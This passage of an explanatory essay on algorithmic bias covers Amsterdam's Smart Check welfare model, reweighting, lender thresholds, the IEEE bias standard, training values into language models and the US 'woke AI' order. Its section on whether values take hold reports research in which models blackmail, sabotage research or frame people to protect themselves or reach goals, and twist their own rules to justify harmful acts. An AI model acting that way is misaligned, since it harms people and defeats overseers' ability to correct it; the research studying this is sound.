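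Similar edits do not always work so well. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study in which Nguyen and Tan roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models, but the result carried over poorly to differently worded prompts. An employer also can't edit a commercial model that it reaches only through a provider, because the edit requires access to the model's internals. The edit also has to target a known trait. Karvonen and Marks tested two races and two sexes, so their results are little evidence of how well the method would work for age or disability.

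### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Most of this evidence comes from stored data or invented applicants. Amsterdam tried reweighting on a system that it then used on real people and published enough information for journalists to examine the results.

Amsterdam designed Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit applicants at home, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It trained a model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as assets, housing and previous benefits. It left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

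The first model was biased anyway, wrongly flagging people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The table gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, taken from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
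| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. However, the same model was wrong about a larger share of the Dutch people it flagged than of the other people it flagged.

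The city changed the weights in the same directions as Kamiran and Calders's formula would. It gave people with non-Western nationalities less weight and people with Western ones more among past cases that had merited investigation, and did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the reweighted model put them at an even greater disadvantage. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

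Between April and August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors.

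The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' less favourable account of the model's performance deserves weight because it is based on counts the city supplied. The city's caution about bias is reasonable, because whether chance could explain the gap between women and men depends on how often the model wrongly flagged men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would give a z of about 1.8, which chance could explain. If it wrongly flagged 25% of the men, z would be about 2.5, which chance could not easily explain.

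Differences between the training data and real applicants explain part of the failure. More than half of the past investigations in the training data had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A threshold suited to the training data would therefore flag too many real applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but Lighthouse Reports notes that a low threshold would not explain why the bias had reversed. The people a system assesses can also change gradually, which is called drift, so the city would have had to keep testing the system even if it had started with a suitable threshold.

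Staff wanted another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure the model didn't discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's consultants.

Reweighting might still work elsewhere, because the city in this trial corrected for only one trait, by one measure, on data unlike the cases it would face. But the city had consulted experts, used a model that people could inspect and tested for bias in advance, so other institutions should not expect to succeed just by following the same steps.

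### Human review

Smart Check never rejected anyone by itself. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

Human review can stop a wrong prediction from becoming a wrong decision, but reviewers have biases too. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch people more often than others. Reviewers may also follow a biased recommendation, as participants did in the University of Washington experiment, or leave the bias largely in place, as the doctors using the American health software did.

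Reviewers who read only the files of people an employer's model has selected can remove mistaken selections but cannot rescue anyone the model rejected. Suppose managers underrated 100 capable people in group B, so that 135 of the 800 people the model rejected are capable. A reviewer who reads a random 100 of those 800 files, without seeing the scores, should find about 17 capable people if the review is accurate. Based on the labels, the employer would expect only five. The review would help those 17 people and give the employer evidence that its labels are wrong.

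### Not using the system

Some critics wanted the city to abandon Smart Check rather than repair it. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, called for this in March 2022, before the pilot. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing so much personal data. The city removed some inputs in response, including age, but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that the system could produce equal results for migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain districts.

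The Dutch tax authorities' search for childcare-benefit fraud, which used an algorithm, led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over it in 2021. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to prevent algorithmic discrimination completely, partly because one can establish it only after it has happened. Weerts suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place, but finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using such algorithms.

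Withdrawing a system does not remove bias if the old process was biased too. After withdrawing Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to the caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back was also a decision, though people did not treat it as one. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times.

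A fair comparison would apply the same measures to the model, the caseworkers and any simpler alternative, such as checking a random sample of applications, and would weigh the consequences of each kind of mistake. De Zwart proposed using the technology differently, to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. A false positive would then lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

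## Using bias deliberately to express an institution's values

Amsterdam could not reweight its model until someone had decided which kind of error to equalise. Some engineers and philosophers think institutions should make all such choices on purpose and in the open. Their argument has three premises:

1. Every decision system favours some outcomes over others.
2. If nobody chooses which outcomes a system favours, past data and default settings will decide.
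3. An institution that answers for its decisions should choose these preferences openly instead of inheriting them.

The first premise follows from the need for assumptions and for judgements about errors. It is safe but weak, because it covers both a preference for men and a preference for applicants who can do the job. The second premise is mostly right. A hiring model trained on past decisions learns the preferences of the managers who made them, and a bank that leaves its software's threshold at 50% treats a default and the rejection of a good loan as equally bad, perhaps without noticing. Many newer language models slightly favour Black and female names, which may be another bias that nobody chose.

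The third premise is the most open to dispute, because an institution could choose worse preferences than those it would have inherited. The argument therefore needs some reason to expect that choosing openly will improve them.

### The IEEE standard and its bias profile

The best-known version of this idea comes from the working group that wrote IEEE's standard on algorithmic bias. In IEEE's article about the project, Clifton gives the example of a shop that offers its customers a credit card. Its software should be biased against people who cannot pay, but a bias against men or women would be unwanted. Another member, Clare James, says an app that helps women manage their health should be biased towards women. Both use "bias" in the neutral sense that Johnson defends.

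Ansgar Koene, who used to chair the group, offers a test for telling wanted from unwanted bias. A difference in decisions is probably unwanted if it does not come from a difference in the input that is relevant to the task. The test works well when two résumés differ only in the name. In harder cases, the answer depends on how the institution has defined the task. The American health software passes if its task was to predict spending, but fails if it was to find the sickest patients.

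IEEE published the final standard, IEEE 7003-2024, in January 2025 and offers it free of charge (IEEE, 2025). The IEEE working group describes the goal as "optimizing productive bias" while reducing harmful bias. The main tool is a "bias profile", which documents all considerations about bias from a system's design until its retirement, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The working group also wants organisations to repeat the exercise at regular intervals and whenever they put a system to a new use. A company could fill in a profile honestly and still choose a bad preference, so it matters a lot whether people who might object can read the profile.

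### The world as it is and the world as it should be

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch point out in *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) that when the labels record prejudiced decisions, a perfect result on most fairness measures means only that the model is no more biased than the people it copied. That is fine for a model that predicts whether a bank will accept an application, since an accurate prediction has to account for the bank's prejudices. A model that makes the decision needs a different target, so someone has to specify how the world should be.

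Google's image search is one example. In 2018 only 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, and a search for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of men. Google reportedly changed the search to show more women.

Hellström and colleagues also explain how a developer can use one kind of bias to reduce another. Ordinary training searches a large set of possible models for the one with the smallest error. A developer who wants equal error rates can first remove every model whose error rates differ between groups, then search the rest. This restriction builds in a stronger assumption about what a good model looks like, so it increases inductive bias while reducing unfair bias. The restricted search is much harder, and developers have to approximate it. People who label data can introduce a helpful bias too, for instance by approving more loans for a group that past lenders had turned away.

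Equality is not always the right ideal. Hellström and colleagues doubt that anyone would want to correct arrest rates for violent crime to make them equal for men and women. They also cite the idea from philosophical hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, that people need some prejudgement to understand anything. *Why we need biased AI* (2022) similarly argues that cognitive and ethical biases can improve AI systems.

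Phrases like "the world as it should be" can obscure the difference between two reasons for departing from the records. If managers underrated 100 capable people in group B, correcting the labels makes the records more accurate, which even an employer with no interest in equality should want. Describing that correction as an expression of "values" makes it look optional. If instead the labels are right and B's base rate is low because of poor schooling, selecting more people from B does express the employer's values, specifically its view of what it owes them.

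### How a lender's values set its threshold

A model needs explicit priorities, which some institutions would rather not state. Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management*, studied how the US military might use models for jobs such as promoting officers and recruiting for the Special Forces. They warn that a model can force an organisation "to rank ethical prerogatives that they would prefer not to rank". The Defense Department wants its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, but these aims often conflict. If the department can measure one aim but not another, the measurable one may take priority without anyone deciding that it should.

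A lender's threshold is a simple example of such a ranking. Let b be the value of a loan to someone who repays, c the cost of a default, and p the applicant's chance of repaying. A refusal counts as zero. The expected value of lending is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(b + c). If a default costs four times what a repaid loan is worth, c = 4b and the threshold is 0.8. If the two amounts are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The employer's rule of 1/(1 + r) is the same formula, with r = b/c.

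In the earlier outcome-test example, the lender knew each applicant's exact chance of repaying. In group A, 500 people had a 90% chance and 100 had a 55% chance. In group B, 400 had a 65% chance and 100 had a 55% chance. Everyone else had a 10% chance.

| Result | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loans to group A | 500 | 600 |
| Loans to group B | 0 | 500 |
| Expected repayments | 450 | 820 |
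| Expected defaults | 50 | 280 |
| Total value if b = 1 and c = 4 | 250 | −300 |
| Total value if b = 1 and c = 1 | 400 | 540 |

Both columns use the same model, and each lender applies its threshold equally to both groups. Each threshold is better than the other by the values of the lender that uses it. Yet the cautious lender gives no loans to group B.

For an ordinary bank, b and c are sums of money, which are matters of fact. Values come in when the lender decides whose gains and losses to count. Suppose a public lender also earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, but adds the benefit to the borrower, which it puts at 3. Then b rises to 4 and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5. To be consistent, the lender should also count the harm a default does to the borrower. If that harm is 2, c rises to 6 and the threshold to 0.6, at which the lender would accept 500 people from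 A and 400 from B. Counting both benefit and harm to borrowers therefore lowers the threshold by less than counting the benefit alone, and could raise it if a default were ruinous to them.

All this assumes that the scores are calibrated. If the model underestimates how often people in B repay, even a lender with generous values will turn away people it meant to accept.

### Labels and extra weight for disadvantaged people

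An institution can express its values even more strongly through its choice of label than through its choice of threshold. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, changing the label from total cost to chronic illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. A hospital has to decide what its programme is for before its developers can say which label is right. If it wants to prevent expensive emergencies, it has a reason to predict avoidable costs, but if it wants to help the sickest patients, it should predict illness.

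An institution can also give extra weight to people who are worse off. Suppose the public lender counts gains and losses to low-income borrowers double. The borrower's benefit becomes 6 and the harm from default becomes 4, so b is 7, c is 8 and the threshold for these applicants is 8/15, or about 0.53. A low-income applicant with a 55% chance of repaying would get a loan, while a richer applicant with the same chance would not. If the lender based the weight on race instead of income, the formula would produce separate thresholds by race, which would raise the usual legal problems.

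Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, built free software that asks for these choices one at a time, whereas most toolkits offer a menu of ready-made measures. The user has to answer six questions:

- How much does the institution gain or lose from each kind of decision?
- How much do the people it decides about gain or lose?
- Which groups does the user want to compare?
- What gives people within those groups a claim to equal consideration?
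- Is the aim equality, or something else, such as the best result for the worst-off group?
- How much should the institution give up for fairness when the two conflict?

The software then works out which decision rules offer the best trade-offs. The answers depend on how the score is used, as Green also argued. Hertweck and colleagues add that no set of thresholds can make a tool like COMPAS fair, because the racism in American criminal justice needs deeper reform.

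### Writing values into a language model

The developer of a language model can state its values in words. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character and behaviour that the company wants from its model Claude, and the company uses the text in post-training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) sets out one way to train a model on written principles:

1. Train it on invented documents that describe the principles in many settings.
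2. Show it the principles and ask it questions to which they apply. Keep the answers that follow the principles, then train the model to give those answers without seeing the principles.
3. Ask it more questions, have a second model judge each answer against the principles, and reward the answers that comply.

Examples of good behaviour can fit several different values, and the documents help determine which one a model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B. One copy was first trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. The other was trained on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations that expressed those preferences. Afterwards,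 the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining principles works better than just listing rules. With a bare list of five rules, one model twisted its own rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations instead, at the same total length, reduced it to 2%. The three versions ranked in the same order for a second model, which did this less often to begin with.

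### Whether the values take hold

The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which used fictional tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to protect itself or reach a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced this rate only to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

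The researchers also trained the model less directly, on conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of these conversations worked about as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

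The advice also carried over better to new situations. Training on test-like dilemmas improved scores on the test but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later training.

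However, Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model may learn to describe a set of values without fully adopting them. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov's team tested a limited set of situations and found that only some methods generalized.

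Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's explanation may therefore become a less reliable way to check which values it acts on.

None of these experiments concerned jobs or loans. The nearest evidence comes from Karvonen and Marks, who found that written instructions not to discriminate failed when they made their hiring prompts realistic. Instructions are weaker than training, so this does not prove that trained values would fail. But a model that refuses to blackmail an engineer may still mark down a cover letter in African American English, and an employer can find out whether it does only by testing its own hiring procedure. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

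### Prejudiced institutions and people without a say

The most obvious objection is that an institution's values may be prejudiced. The program at St George's rejected women because it reproduced what the staff had been doing. A supporter of deliberate bias can reply that the school would have had to write down "prefer men", which few institutions would dare to do. This is a good reply when the prejudice is crude, but a weaker one when the prejudice can be put in respectable terms, as when an employer says it wants people who fit its culture. Stating the preference openly then helps only if outsiders can also see how it affects each group.

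A second objection is that borrowers and applicants have no say in the values that decide their cases. Hertweck and colleagues suggest publishing a report of every choice and its justification, so that others can challenge it. *Living constitutions* (2026) goes further and proposes that people take part in writing the principles for national AI models. It contrasts this approach with Claude's constitutions.

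People who are consulted may still have no power over the decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed Smart Check, but the city went ahead with it. Even with wider participation, a majority may approve a preference that harms a minority. Consultation answers the objection only to the extent that the people most affected can change or stop the system.

### Legal limits and the reach of one vendor

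The law forbids some preferences even when an institution adopts them openly. Duke Power stated its high-school requirement plainly and still lost the *Griggs* case. Gelder and colleagues note that even statistical corrections meant to close gaps between groups may be legal in personnel decisions only "in limited circumstances". The argument for deliberate bias therefore applies only to choices the law allows, though these include both of the lender's thresholds.

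One manager with an odd preference affects one company's applicants, but Gelder and colleagues warn that the precision and scale of models can amplify the damage. Suppose ten employers choose separately between requiring a degree and requiring experience. Someone with experience but no degree will probably meet the requirement at a few of them. If all ten use one vendor's model and the vendor has chosen the degree rule, all ten will reject that person.

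Vendors could reduce this problem by letting each employer set its own priorities. A threshold is easy to adjust, but a label is hard to change, and values that a developer has trained into a language model are harder still. An employer that rents such a model also gets the developer's values. If institutions should choose their own values, they have a reason not to rely on one vendor's choices, even good ones. But a vendor that lets customers adjust everything also lets them add their own prejudices.

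### Values as an excuse

An institution may also describe an unfair bias as a value after the fact. Suppose a bank doesn't want to lend to group B. It could say that it values caution and set c at 4 and b at 1, which gives a threshold of 0.8 and rejects everyone in B. The rule doesn't use group membership, so the bank could cite the formula as its reason for the rejections.

Critics can also use the formula to check the bank's threshold against its accounts. If the accounts show that a default costs the bank only 1.5 times what it earns from a repaid loan, the threshold should be 1.5/2.5, or 0.6, and 400 people from B would qualify. The bank would then have to identify some other cost of default or admit that caution is not the reason. Hertweck and colleagues similarly think that having to state the assumptions may help prevent "ethics-washing", in which a company audits its system with an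 unsuitable measure of fairness.

A bank's claim that a deliberate bias expresses its values is also more believable if it fixed those values before it saw the results for each group. The same is true if it applies the same caution to its most profitable customers. Vague values such as "integrity" cannot be checked in these ways, because they do not imply any particular threshold or label.

### The US order against "woke AI"

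In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), the order has two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to favour "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

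Developers also must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This exception resembles the case for choosing biases openly, since under both a preference is more acceptable when it is visible. But the ban applies only to preferences that a developer chooses, not to those a model inherits. A developer that trains a model to draw more women as chief executives has made an intentional judgement, while one that leaves the model drawing mostly men has not, even though that model's output is also skewed towards a particular picture of the world.

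A supporter of the order can answer that the government should buy tools that report facts and leave judgements to officials. That is reasonable for questions with a factual answer, such as how many chief executives are women. It helps little when someone asks for a picture of a chief executive or a ranking of two equally good applicants, because no fact settles what the model should produce.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025), a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. Models under a free, open-source licence are exempt from the memo's requirements, though agencies should still check them against the principles. In a May 2026 letter about its purchasing, the Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce the two principles when they buy language models.

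The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, tried to turn the principles into contract terms. In early 2026 it released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), which it later revised. In August, EPIC (2026) and three other civil-society groups asked the agency to remove the "unbiased AI" provision from the revised draft. They objected that the draft did not define terms such as "objectivity" or explain how to measure them, yet let the government judge compliance using its own benchmarks. A company that failed could lose its contract and have to pay for removing its system. The groups feared this would push developers to adjust their models to the politics of whichever administration was in power.

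Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies that also had major objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the clause at the start of October, effective 19 October, with some of the changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon gave its own buyers guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

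The civil-society groups are worried about more than any one contract clause, because the principles leave "neutral" open to interpretation. A later administration could keep the same wording but count different judgements as ideological.
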